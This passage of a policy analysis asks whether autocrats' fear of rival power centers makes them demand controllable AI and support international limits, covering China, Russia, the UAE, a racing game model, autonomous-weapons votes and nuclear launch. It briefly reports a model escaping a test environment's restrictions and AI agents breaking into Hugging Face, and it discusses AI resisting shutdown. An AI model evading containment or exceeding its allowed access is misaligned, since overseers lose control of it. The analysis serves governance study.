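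The May 2026 guidelines deal specifically with AI agents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorization, and those an agent may make by itself. Even in the last case, the user keeps the right to know and the final say. For sensitive sectors, regulators will decide which uses to allow and can require registration, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, they will rely mostly on companies to assess themselves.

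Reuters reports that the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. But in the translated text, this is a goal for research and tool-building, with no deadline or penalty for missing it.

The guidelines also give the final say to "users", not to the Party or the state. In a government permit office, the user might be a clerk. If the clerk has to confirm 400 of an agent's decisions in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them. His final say protects applicants from some obvious mistakes, but it would do little to protect a ruler from an agent working against the ruler.

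At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi stressed the need to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He also called for measures "to forestall loss of control", in a passage that MIRI quotes. But the first of his four observations was about innovation and openness, including the importance of encouraging open-source AI.

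Xi's speeches influence what officials write, even though they have no enforcement clauses. According to Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), he asked four questions about AI, including how humans can get along with thinking machines. Two months later, in the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 presented the framework as part of the search for answers. TC260 also wrote that AI was starting to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its progress would exceed their ability to predict and control it.

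Chinese leaders have had access to this argument for some time. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that July that self-improving AI could escape control. Officials have described the danger in detail and repeated this at the highest level. This is some of the best evidence for premise 4, at least in China, but premise 5 also requires them to act on the danger.

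### What the law requires

Beijing can regulate AI quickly when it wants to. On April 10, 2026, five state agencies issued binding rules for AI companions, which imitate a human personality and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. The rules took effect on July 15 and, according to *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), forbid companies from inducing emotional dependence or offering minors a virtual partner or relative. Several large companies restricted or withdrew agents that users had created, though the study does not attribute any particular decision to the rules.

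China has nothing comparable for AI that might resist shutdown. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, the AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law introduced no new legal requirements. The legislature has put an AI law on its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that no official draft has appeared. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on testing the safety of agents, describes a planned standard for agents that would become mandatory for companies once officials finished it.

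This may be partly because companions are easier to regulate. An inspector can check whether an app offers a virtual girlfriend to a fifteen-year-old, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a capable agent would resist shutdown. TC260 has at least begun to work on the problem, publishing a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, most of the report covers near-term problems such as data leaks, but the report also includes limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

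Courts may put more pressure on developers than these documents do. China's Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which a company is liable for harm caused by AI software only if the company was at fault. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under the official commentary, developers must take more care the more autonomous their AI is, and the standard is stricter for AI with a physical body. A developer therefore has a financial reason to keep an autonomous system under control. But lawsuits come after the harm, so they would not help a ruler who had already lost power to his AI.

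### Putting agents to work

The government that wrote these warnings also wants agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027. The May guidelines list 19 areas of use, from farming to finance. They encourage officials to explore agents that help approve permits, review evidence for courts and recognize abnormal behavior in public places. A separate plan for manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls for 1,000 exemplary companies and 500 typical uses of AI.

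*政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on government agents by the state research academy CAICT and Peking University, describes these agents as moving from proofs of concept to large-scale use. It defines them as systems that make independent decisions, use tools and carry out tasks within government.

This enthusiasm is compatible with premise 5, because a government can use a million agents and still be able to stop each of them. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears of runaway agents exaggerated, since people can limit an agent's computing power, spending and permissions, or shut it down. These controls should work against a single agent that exceeds its budget, but they are less reassuring where several agents, each within its own permissions, can together undo a stop order, as in Sahoo and Shenk's model government.

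Beijing also wants lower levels of government to use the same AI systems as their superiors instead of adopting their own, according to CAC and NDRC's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). This would save money and make it harder for a provincial leader to acquire an AI that only he controlled. An autocrat who feared rival power centers would want such a rule. Although the rule guards against disloyal officials, it makes a hidden fault in the shared model more dangerous, because every office below would have the same fault.

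### Models that nobody can recall

China's support for open-weight models is its hardest policy to reconcile with premise 5. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can run or alter the model, and the company cannot shut down the copies or find out how many there are. The product recalls in the May guidelines would be useless against these copies.

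Releasing a model's weights weakens even the control that Beijing cares about most, censorship, because outsiders can retrain the model. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity retrained R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress, and published its version for anyone to download.

Chinese regulators know about the risks of open models. Sheehan and Singer call the 2025 framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of them. TC260 warned that faults in an open model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. But the only remedy it proposed was to better assess how such flaws spread.

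The risks became more concrete in August 2026, when, Reuters reports, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Chinese developers argue that openness also helps defenders, who can inspect and adapt the models. When OpenAI agents broke into the model library Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff investigated with GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because more restricted American models were less useful.

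Beijing may still tighten its policy. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of the newer GLM-5.3 in September and new export controls on AI in October, but concluded that the controls were "not the end of open weight". In the spring, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse of leading models were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating.

A ruler who thinks current models are too weak to threaten him could reasonably let developers publish them and still keep later, more capable ones secret. Allowing publication now therefore does not prove that he is indifferent to losing control. But he is relying on his officials to recognize the first dangerous model before its developer publishes it, because they cannot withdraw it afterward.

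### An army whose commander distrusts it

Xi has publicly shown how little he trusts his officers. In October 2025, the authorities expelled nine of them from the Communist Party, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, through which Xi commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In January 2026, the defense ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking officer. Xi also doubts some officers' competence. Since 2015, official military media have repeated his complaint that some commanders cannot assess a situation, understand their orders or make decisions in battle.

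Machines that needed fewer officers might therefore appeal to him, and the PLA is developing them. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground vehicles. Chinese diplomats have meanwhile been cautious in public. In September 2026, Reuters reports, a Chinese deputy ambassador to the United Nations urged governments to avoid an arms race in military AI.

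Distrust also gives Xi reasons to hold back. The Party controls the PLA partly by making people share decisions. Most units have a political commissar alongside the commander, and Party committees make the most important decisions. If a drone chooses a target in two seconds, a committee has no time to review the choice. The Party could write its rules into the drone's software instead, but it would then have to trust the programmers and the officers who maintain it.

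Xi also has to trust the people who buy the weapons. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department for five years and later became defense minister, lost his Party membership in 2024 for taking and giving bribes. Officials who take bribes might accept an autonomous weapon that had failed its tests. Officers may also doubt the technology. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that Chinese defense experts worried about whether military AI was trustworthy enough to use.

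Xi's distrust of his officers probably makes him favor some kinds of automation over others. An AI that reads officers' messages, tracks their units and sends the results to Beijing strengthens his control over them, as does one that helps headquarters plan a campaign without relying on regional commanders. An AI that lets a distant unit fight by itself weakens his control, because whoever controls that unit can act without him.

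In wartime, however, he may have to accept the second kind. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its headquarters, the drone must either operate autonomously or stop fighting. An army that expects jamming will therefore want autonomous drones in the places where a distrustful ruler can supervise them least. There is little public evidence of how Xi weighs these considerations, and this conclusion rests mainly on how the PLA is organized.

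### Russia and the United Arab Emirates

Russia's leaders have been more concerned with who makes AI than with whether anyone can stop it. Its national AI strategy, which Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and amended in 2024, lists technological sovereignty as a principle. In November 2025, Putin said that Russia could not let itself depend critically on foreign AI models. An AI ethics code that large Russian companies signed in 2021 calls for human supervision of AI, but it is voluntary.

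The war in Ukraine has given Russia a strong reason to build autonomous weapons, since both sides jam each other's drones. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. The drone reportedly used a computing module from the American company Nvidia. If the report is correct, Russia put its need for a working weapon ahead of its wish for technological sovereignty, and it does not seem to have insisted on human control of each attack.

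Putin took these risks even though Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries had marched on Moscow only two years earlier. A drone that chooses among targets at the front for half an hour does not threaten the Kremlin. The greater risk to him is that a commander will turn such drones on the capital, and he can address that by controlling the commander and the supply of drones. Russian conduct fits premise 2 better than premise 5.

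The United Arab Emirates is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies with a small population and without a large technology industry like China's. Its government announced in 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. In 2026 it announced a plan to hand half of federal operations to AI agents. An official charter from 2024 includes human oversight among its 12 principles, but the charter is not a law, and the government has publicized its AI adoption targets far more.

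The Emirates has also accepted more foreign AI than Beijing or Moscow would. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. A year later, OpenAI and several partners announced a giant data center in Abu Dhabi. The arrangement depends on American chips, so Washington can influence it through export licenses. Small monarchies have long relied on foreign powers for protection, and the Emirates' rulers may consider an American company less dangerous than a local general. But they could suddenly lose access, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June 2026. As a partial safeguard, the Emirates has developed its own models, including the open-weight Falcon series.

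Neither Russia nor the UAE has made the ability to stop AI a prominent condition of using it. Two countries are a small sample, and secret military rules may be stricter than public ones. Still, their records suggest that China's interest in the risk of losing control of AI comes from something more specific than being an autocracy. The most likely source is its large community of AI scientists, some of whom have access to its leaders.

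### What democracies require

On paper, the European Union has the strictest general rule on human control of AI, although autocracies should have stricter rules than democracies if fear of rivals makes autocrats unusually eager for controllable AI. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or override its output and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Unlike TC260's circuit breakers, this requirement is legally binding and backed by fines, but the Act does not cover military systems.

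*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes how the United States has relied on voluntary federal standards and a mix of state laws. California's SB 53, for example, requires large AI developers to report serious incidents, including a loss of control that injures or kills someone. China has stronger general powers over its companies, which must register their algorithms with the state. But as of March 2026, none of the agent products the paper discusses had launched under a binding standard written for agents.

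Singapore, which political scientists often place between democracy and autocracy, has published voluntary guidance on agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists four occasions on which the guidance calls for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behavior and any limits the user has set. These resemble the limits in China's May guidelines. The similarity suggests that officials in different kinds of states are responding to the same practical problem, that an agent can spend money or delete files before anyone notices.

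### Three explanations for the record

Most of the May guidelines look like ordinary product regulation. Officials sort products by risk, test the dangerous ones and can recall those that fail, as they might with cars or medicines. The court's opinion on fault and the ban on virtual partners for minors look similarly ordinary, so a government that did not fear for its survival could have written nearly all of these measures.

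Fear of foreign technology explains much of the rest. Beijing blocked the sale of the agent company Manus to an American buyer about two weeks before it issued the guidelines, and *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes the timing as a sign that China now treats agents as a strategic industry. In September 2026, the state security minister warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Support for open weights fits this fear too, because foreign companies that build on Chinese models become less dependent on American ones. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Schaefer interprets even the tighter rules and slower model releases as part of a decade-long effort to supply the AI that developing countries use. Fear of foreign technology explains Russia's policies well but the Emirates' poorly.

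Authoritarian rulers show their fear of a rival power center most clearly in how they treat the people around AI. The Chinese government disciplines technology executives, purges generals and wants local governments to share their superiors' models. Its officials write about AI itself seizing power mostly as a future risk, and they have imposed few legal duties to address it. Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

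Powerful systems with no tested way to shut them down would count against premise 5, and China's open-weight releases come close to that. Defenders of the premise can fairly reply for now that the models are not yet powerful enough to count, but that reply will become less convincing with each release. Two decisions should be better evidence than further speeches: whether the mandatory standard for agents requires companies to demonstrate a working shutdown, and whether Beijing stops a leading company from publishing a model because nobody could recall it.

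## Whether wanting control at home leads to support for international limits

A ruler can insist on being able to stop every AI system in his country and still refuse to sign a treaty that would slow AI development. He faces the danger of foreign attack as well as coups and revolts. An invasion ended Saddam Hussein's rule in 2003, and a ruler who expects a rival to use better AI against him may build his own even if he doesn't fully trust it. Premise 6, that rulers who want controllable AI at home will back international limits, therefore depends on whether they fear their own AI more than their rivals' power.

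### A game between two rulers

Two rulers must each choose between racing toward more powerful AI and holding back. A ruler who races alone gets a payoff of 4, because he gains an advantage over his rival. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. A ruler who holds back alone gets 0, because he is then at his rival's mercy.

Racing also carries a danger at home. Let $d$ be a ruler's expected loss from his own AI escaping control, the probability of escape multiplied by the harm it would do him. His payoff is lower by $d$ whenever he races.

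| The ruler's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Ruler races | $4-d$ | $2-d$ |

Racing is better for the ruler only when $d$ is below 1 if the rival holds back, or below 2 if the rival races.

When $d$ is below 1 for both rulers, they face a prisoner's dilemma: each races regardless of what he expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had held back. When $d$ is above 2, both hold back even without a treaty. Between 1 and 2, each ruler wants to do whatever the other does, so both racing and both holding back are stable, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other.

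If a ruler thinks his rival will hold back with probability $p$, holding back gives him $3p$ on average and racing gives him $2+2p-d$. He should hold back when

$$p>2-d$$

A ruler with a $d$ of 1.2 has to be more than 80 percent sure of his rival, while one with a $d$ of 1.8 needs to be only 20 percent sure.

The two rulers may not be equally afraid. If one has a $d$ of 1.5 and the other has a $d$ of 0.5, the less fearful ruler will race whatever the other does. The more fearful one, knowing this, will race too, because a payoff of 0.5 is better than 0. An observer might conclude that he was never worried about losing control, when he raced only because the other ruler would not hold back.

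A payoff of 0 may also understate the harm of falling behind. If a ruler expects that holding back alone would lead to defeat and the end of his regime, he might value that outcome at −1. He would then keep racing against a racing rival until $d$ reached 3. Mutual restraint would still be stable when $d$ is above 1, so an agreement would remain possible despite the fear of defeat, but it would require trust over a wider range of $d$.

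Premise 5 can even work against premise 6, because success in controlling AI at home makes racing safer. If a ruler's engineers develop shutdown mechanisms good enough to cut $d$ from 1.5 to 0.5, he no longer has a reason to hold back, even with a rival he trusts completely.

### When the rival's AI escapes

So far, each ruler's payoffs have included harm only from his own AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that loses control of its AI endangers every other state. Let $e$ be the ruler's expected loss from his rival's AI escaping, which he suffers whenever the rival races. He then gets $-e$ if he alone holds back and $2-d-e$ if both race.

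Holding back alone protects a ruler from his own AI, but a treaty that stops both rulers also protects him from his rival's. The treaty is worth 5 more to him than holding back alone if $e$ is 2, and 3 more if $e$ is zero.

However, $e$ does not change the point at which he prefers to race, because he suffers it whether or not he races. If $d$ is 0.5, he would still get 3.5 by racing secretly while his rival kept the treaty, but only 3 if he kept it too. A ruler who mainly fears foreign AI therefore has strong reasons to want a treaty and some reason to cheat on it.

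He also has more to lose if his rival catches him. Suppose discovery ends the treaty and both sides race. With a $d$ of 0.5 and no fear of the rival's AI, he should cheat unless the chance of discovery is above 25 percent. If $e$ is 2, a chance above 12.5 percent deters him.

Beijing may be in roughly this position. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Communist Party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a new model under commercial pressure. The Party believes it has its own companies under control. In the game's terms, its $d$ is low and its $e$ is high. The think tank infers this from the Party's interest in staying in power, not from internal documents, but the inference fits both China's official warnings about loss of control and its support for open-weight models. A government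 in this position would be keener on limits for American companies than on limits for its own.

Hendrycks and his coauthors add that a rival who keeps control of a very powerful AI would also threaten other states' survival. They expect states to respond to either danger by sabotaging each other's AI projects through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers. If the threat of sabotage reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to below 3, mutual restraint would be stable even for rulers who don't fear their own AI.

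An autocrat who dislikes foreign inspectors might prefer this arrangement to a treaty. But he would have to know what his rivals were building and be able to tell sabotage from accidents at home. A ruler who suspects plots everywhere might treat a power failure at a data center as an attack.

### What would raise or lower an insecure ruler's fear

A ruler acts on his own estimate of $d$, which may be far from the true value. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. The first expects that the first state to build superintelligence will keep control of it and dominate the world. The second expects humanity to lose control. The third doubts that AI will be transformative enough for either outcome. A ruler who listens to the first group will have a low $d$ and think that coming second would be ruinous, so he will race.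 One who listens to the second group will have a high $d$. One who listens to the third will have little reason either to race desperately or to make sacrifices for a treaty.

Several things would lower $d$ for an insecure ruler in particular. One is that he may not expect to be in office when the AI escapes. Suppose a ruler who was certain to still be in power would lose 1.6 on average from an escape. A ruler with a 90 percent chance of lasting that long then has a $d$ of about 1.4, but one with a 50 percent chance has a $d$ of 0.8 and should race whatever his rival does. This assumes that he doesn't care what happens after he falls, which is less likely if he has children or hopes for a quiet exile.

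He may also receive worse information. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and has no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A ruler who took this warning seriously would raise his estimate of $d$, but his officials may not pass it on.

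Regime insecurity and a visible AI accident at home would also raise $d$. An insecure regime can break down after a shock that a stable one would survive, so a rogue AI that cut off electricity and bank payments for a week might set off a revolt. An autocrat would probably be more alarmed by an accident in his own country than by any foreign report.

On balance, personalist rulers are likely to act on a lower $d$ than institutionalized regimes, mainly because they hear less bad news and have shorter time horizons. This is a judgment based on their incentives, since nobody has measured $d$ for any government.

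### How states have voted on autonomous weapons

The longest record of how governments respond when others ask them to limit AI comes from talks on autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed these weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers.

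The record is an imperfect test of premise 6, because $d$ is small for weapons that operate far from the ruler's capital. A government's votes on these weapons are better evidence of whether it will give up a military advantage than of how it would treat AI that could escape control altogether.

The UN General Assembly has voted several times on non-binding resolutions about military uses of AI. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the states that voted against or abstained on a December 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, and the United Nations published the same information for a broader resolution on military AI a year later.

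| State | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Military AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| North Korea | Against | Against |
| Belarus | Against | Abstained |
| Iran | Abstained | Abstained |
| Saudi Arabia | Abstained | Abstained |
| United States | Neither opposed nor abstained | Against |
| India | Abstained | Neither opposed nor abstained |
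| Israel | Abstained | Against |

Most autocracies are missing from this table because they supported the limits. According to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), 166 of the 193 member states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, and 27 opposed it, abstained or did not vote. Even if all 27 were autocracies, 65 of the 92 autocracies that Kaire counts would have voted in favor, assuming that all 92 are UN members and were already autocracies at the time of the vote. The true number is higher because the 27 included Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, which are democracies.

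Few of these 65 or more governments could build advanced autonomous weapons, so they would have given up little under a ban, and it might have protected them from stronger states. Premise 6 is therefore easiest to confirm among the autocracies whose consent to limits matters least.

Exposure to war seems to explain the other votes better than regime type does. Ukraine abstained, as did five democracies on NATO's eastern edge, all of which have reason to fear a Russian attack. So did India and Israel, which both have hostile neighbors. Their governments want responsible rules but fear an enemy who ignores them, a problem that the Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described as a "prisoner's dilemma", according to The Conversation's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* (2026).

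The United States changed its vote on military AI even though its form of government stayed the same. It supported a UN resolution in 2024, before Donald Trump returned to office, and opposed a similar one in 2025 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", but the 2025 resolution called for much less, mainly that states work on the issue and meet for three days to discuss it.

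In February 2026, a summit on military AI in La Coruña, Spain, produced a nonbinding commitment to human oversight, testing and risk assessment. Fewer than half of the countries present signed it. The United States, China, Russia and Israel declined, according to *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from CIGI, a Canadian think tank. The commentary also quotes a Russian diplomat who acknowledged in 2023 that many delegations put human control first, but said that "for the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different."

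### The Geneva decision

Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva in November to decide what to do next. A bloc of seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaign group's count of 98 states that supported this or were open to it. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

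Russia held up the conference on its first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened over the rest of the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday, delegates were discussing a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text called for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by 3:30 the text contained neither.

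The final decision gives government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide only afterward whether it will be binding. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms and had proposed taking five years.

Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says that diplomats accused Russia of stalling but thought the Americans were looking for a compromise. South Korea, Japan, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a nonbinding agreement. China and Iran were among the states willing to accept a new protocol.

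Two autocracies were thus more open to a new protocol than several democracies, while Russia, another autocracy, did more than any other state to prevent one. This fits poorly with a general rule that autocrats favor limits. Russia's behavior also shows that the support of most autocrats is not enough to secure a treaty, since one ruler at war can block it for everyone.

### What China would ban

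China's openness to a ban depends on which weapons the ban would cover. In 2018, its diplomats told the Geneva talks that China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese position paper from that year listed five characteristics of such weapons:

- They are lethal.
- They act without human intervention or control throughout their task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
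- They kill regardless of the conditions or the target.
- They learn by themselves and develop abilities beyond what people expect.

In a 2022 paper, China called weapons with these characteristics unacceptable. It considered highly autonomous weapons acceptable if people could suspend them at any time and they complied with the laws of war.

Read literally, the definition covers only a weapon that has all five characteristics. It excludes a drone that hunts tanks by itself if the drone can tell a tank from a bus, or if an operator can call it back. A manufacturer could also avoid the definition by preventing the software from learning after the weapon leaves the factory. Few armies would want a weapon that killed indiscriminately and could not be recalled, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so a ban limited to such weapons would require China to give up almost nothing.

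The definition also leaves many weapons in neither category. If an enemy jams the radio link to a drone that attacks only artillery, nobody can suspend the drone, so it fails China's test for acceptable weapons. But the ban does not cover it, because it does not kill indiscriminately.

Yet the list includes the weapon that a ruler worried about rival power centers should fear most, one that nobody can stop and that learns more than anyone intended. The definition is consistent with a narrow form of premise 6. It would forbid uncontrollable weapons but leave China free to build almost any weapon that its commanders could control. It is equally consistent with a wish to appear responsible without any military sacrifice, and the definition alone doesn't show which motive matters more.

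### Cheaper reasons to back limits

A government may support limits because it is behind. Suppose mutual racing gives the leading state 3 and the follower 1, instead of 2 each, while mutual restraint still gives each 3. If $d$ is 0.5 for both, the leader gains only 0.5 from a treaty, but the follower gains 2.5. A follower may therefore call for limits without any unusual fear of losing control. The leader may dismiss these calls as a trick even when the follower is sincere.

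Chinese demands often concern American companies. In early September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers took as China's conditions for talks with the United States, according to the Center for American Progress. CCTV argued that if Washington wanted rules, it should first apply them to its own companies, starting with an investigation of Anthropic and independent audits. The think tank notes that much of this is already happening. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced models from 2028. If Beijing's demand was sincere, these steps should make it easier to satisfy.

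A second motive is to win support among developing countries, many of which want binding rules on autonomous weapons. China can please them by accepting a new protocol in Geneva, and it risks little as long as Russia and the United States are likely to block one. But it did not sign the commitment in La Coruña, which it could have done without anyone else's consent. Xi Jinping has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. At its launch he promised openness, which many listeners took to mean continued access to free Chinese models. Strict international limits could make that promise hard to keep.

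Beijing also wants to weaken American export controls on advanced chips. CCTV's other condition was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". Any serious talks on AI safety would need a distinction like this, but it would also help China argue that chip controls are about competition and should not be part of a safety regime. China's need for that argument grew in mid-November, when the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers.

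China's support can still be useful if it comes from these motives. A government that joins a treaty to get chips still has to comply if violations would mean losing them. But its support would last only as long as the benefit, whereas fear of losing control should grow as AI becomes more capable. China would show that fear more clearly if it supported a limit that left the chip controls in place and bound Chinese companies as tightly as American ones.

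### Skeptical and hopeful views of the United States and China

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the skeptics' main argument in September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. "We can't pause," he said, because the Chinese would not. In the game, a ruler could say this as an excuse if $d$ is below 1, or sincerely if $d$ is between 1 and 2, so his statement is not enough to tell which case applies to him. The skeptics can also point out that the two governments' meeting later that month produced a channel for reporting AI incidents but no limit on AI.

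Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On November 20, Bessent announced that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). In the same interview, he said that American companies had to keep their lead over China. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. One drone strike on a vehicle, or even ten thousand such strikes, might not count as a major action. The day after Bessent's announcement, the United States still refused in Geneva to commit to a binding treaty.

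The Center for American Progress makes the hopeful case that the two governments don't need to trust each other to cooperate, as long as each understands how dangerous it would be to lose control. The Party would have a selfish reason to cooperate, since a rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. In the game, this reasoning is correct if $d$ is above 2 on both sides. Below 2, self-interest is not enough unless each side also has some assurance about what the other is doing.

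There is some sign that $d$ is rising in Washington. According to the think tank, a government hostile to regulation created a secret licensing system for the most advanced models within a few months. That system exempts Chinese open-weight models, so the United States currently restricts its own companies more than Chinese ones. This is hard to explain as racing, though officials may have been thinking more about cyberattacks than about AI escaping control.

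The skeptics are more persuasive about the near future. Neither government has yet given up anything significant to slow the other, and the Shenzhen agreement lets each decide what its terms mean. But the hopeful view does not depend on what the two leaders want today, because a serious accident could raise $d$ in both capitals within days. A channel for reporting incidents would then be more useful than it looks now.

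### The Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, to agree to a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

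The three parts of the proposal would test premise 6 to different degrees. China could endorse human intervention without conceding anything, because Xi has already said that AI must stay under human control. Incident reporting would be harder to accept, since a government would have to admit failures that its rivals and its own citizens could use against it. Independent checks would be harder still, though how much harder would depend largely on whether the checkers came from outside the country. If Beijing accepted checks on its own developers without asking for chips in return, that would be the best evidence so far that an autocrat's wish for control at home can lead him to support international limits.

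## Human control over nuclear launch as common ground between rival states

The United States and China agreed on one narrow form of human control in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear launch is a good test of premise 6, because an AI that could launch missiles without permission would be the most dangerous rival power center a ruler could create. If autocrats' fear of rivals makes them support limits on AI anywhere, it should do so here. But a ruler with nuclear weapons also has to fear a surprise attack that kills him before he can order a launch, and a machine able to retaliate after his death might deter such an attack.

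### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always be ready when the right person orders their use, and must never go off otherwise. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, call this the "always-never dilemma" and cite the political scientist Scott Sagan, who thinks that no organization can fully meet both demands. Many precautions that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. For example, requiring a missile crew to have a code from the capital prevents a rogue officer from launching, but it also prevents the crew from retaliating after an enemy has destroyed the capital.

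An autocrat has to prevent his own generals from using nuclear weapons without his approval, since a general with a usable warhead could defy or threaten him. For decades, China stored most of its warheads apart from their missiles. Whatever the motive, this made an unauthorized launch very difficult but would have slowed retaliation.

A ruler who keeps launch authority to himself has his own reasons to deny it to machines. A system that could launch by itself would have a power he has refused to every general. He would have to trust the programmers who set its launch conditions and anyone able to feed false data to its sensors. He would also lose some of his freedom to back down in a crisis.

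However, an autocrat might welcome automation that carries out his orders. Horowitz and his coauthors note that a regime afraid of a coup could automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Suppose a missile force needs 2,000 officers to pass on and carry out a launch order. Any of them might refuse, and some might join a plot. If software reduced the number to 40, the ruler could choose them all himself. He could then sincerely promise that a human would make the decision to launch, even though software had replaced nearly all the officers who could refuse to carry it out.

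### Retaliation after the ruler's death

If only one person can order a launch, an enemy has a reason to kill that person first. The danger is greatest in a personalist regime, where there may be nobody else who can give a valid order. In an institutionalized regime, a colleague can more easily take over.

The ruler can launch as soon as he receives warning of an attack, but the warning may be false. He can authorize officers in advance to retaliate if he dies, but they might misuse that authority while he is alive. Or he can automate retaliation, which carries less risk of a coup than giving a general that authority.

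But the machine would need a way to tell whether an enemy had killed him. Silence from the palace could mean a nuclear strike, a power failure or a coup. Plotters often try to cut a ruler's communications, so a machine that treated silence as proof of an attack might respond to a coup by starting a nuclear war.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's answer to this problem was a system called Perimeter. Former Soviet officers have described it in interviews, though their accounts differ on the details. Horowitz and his coauthors reconstruct it roughly as follows:

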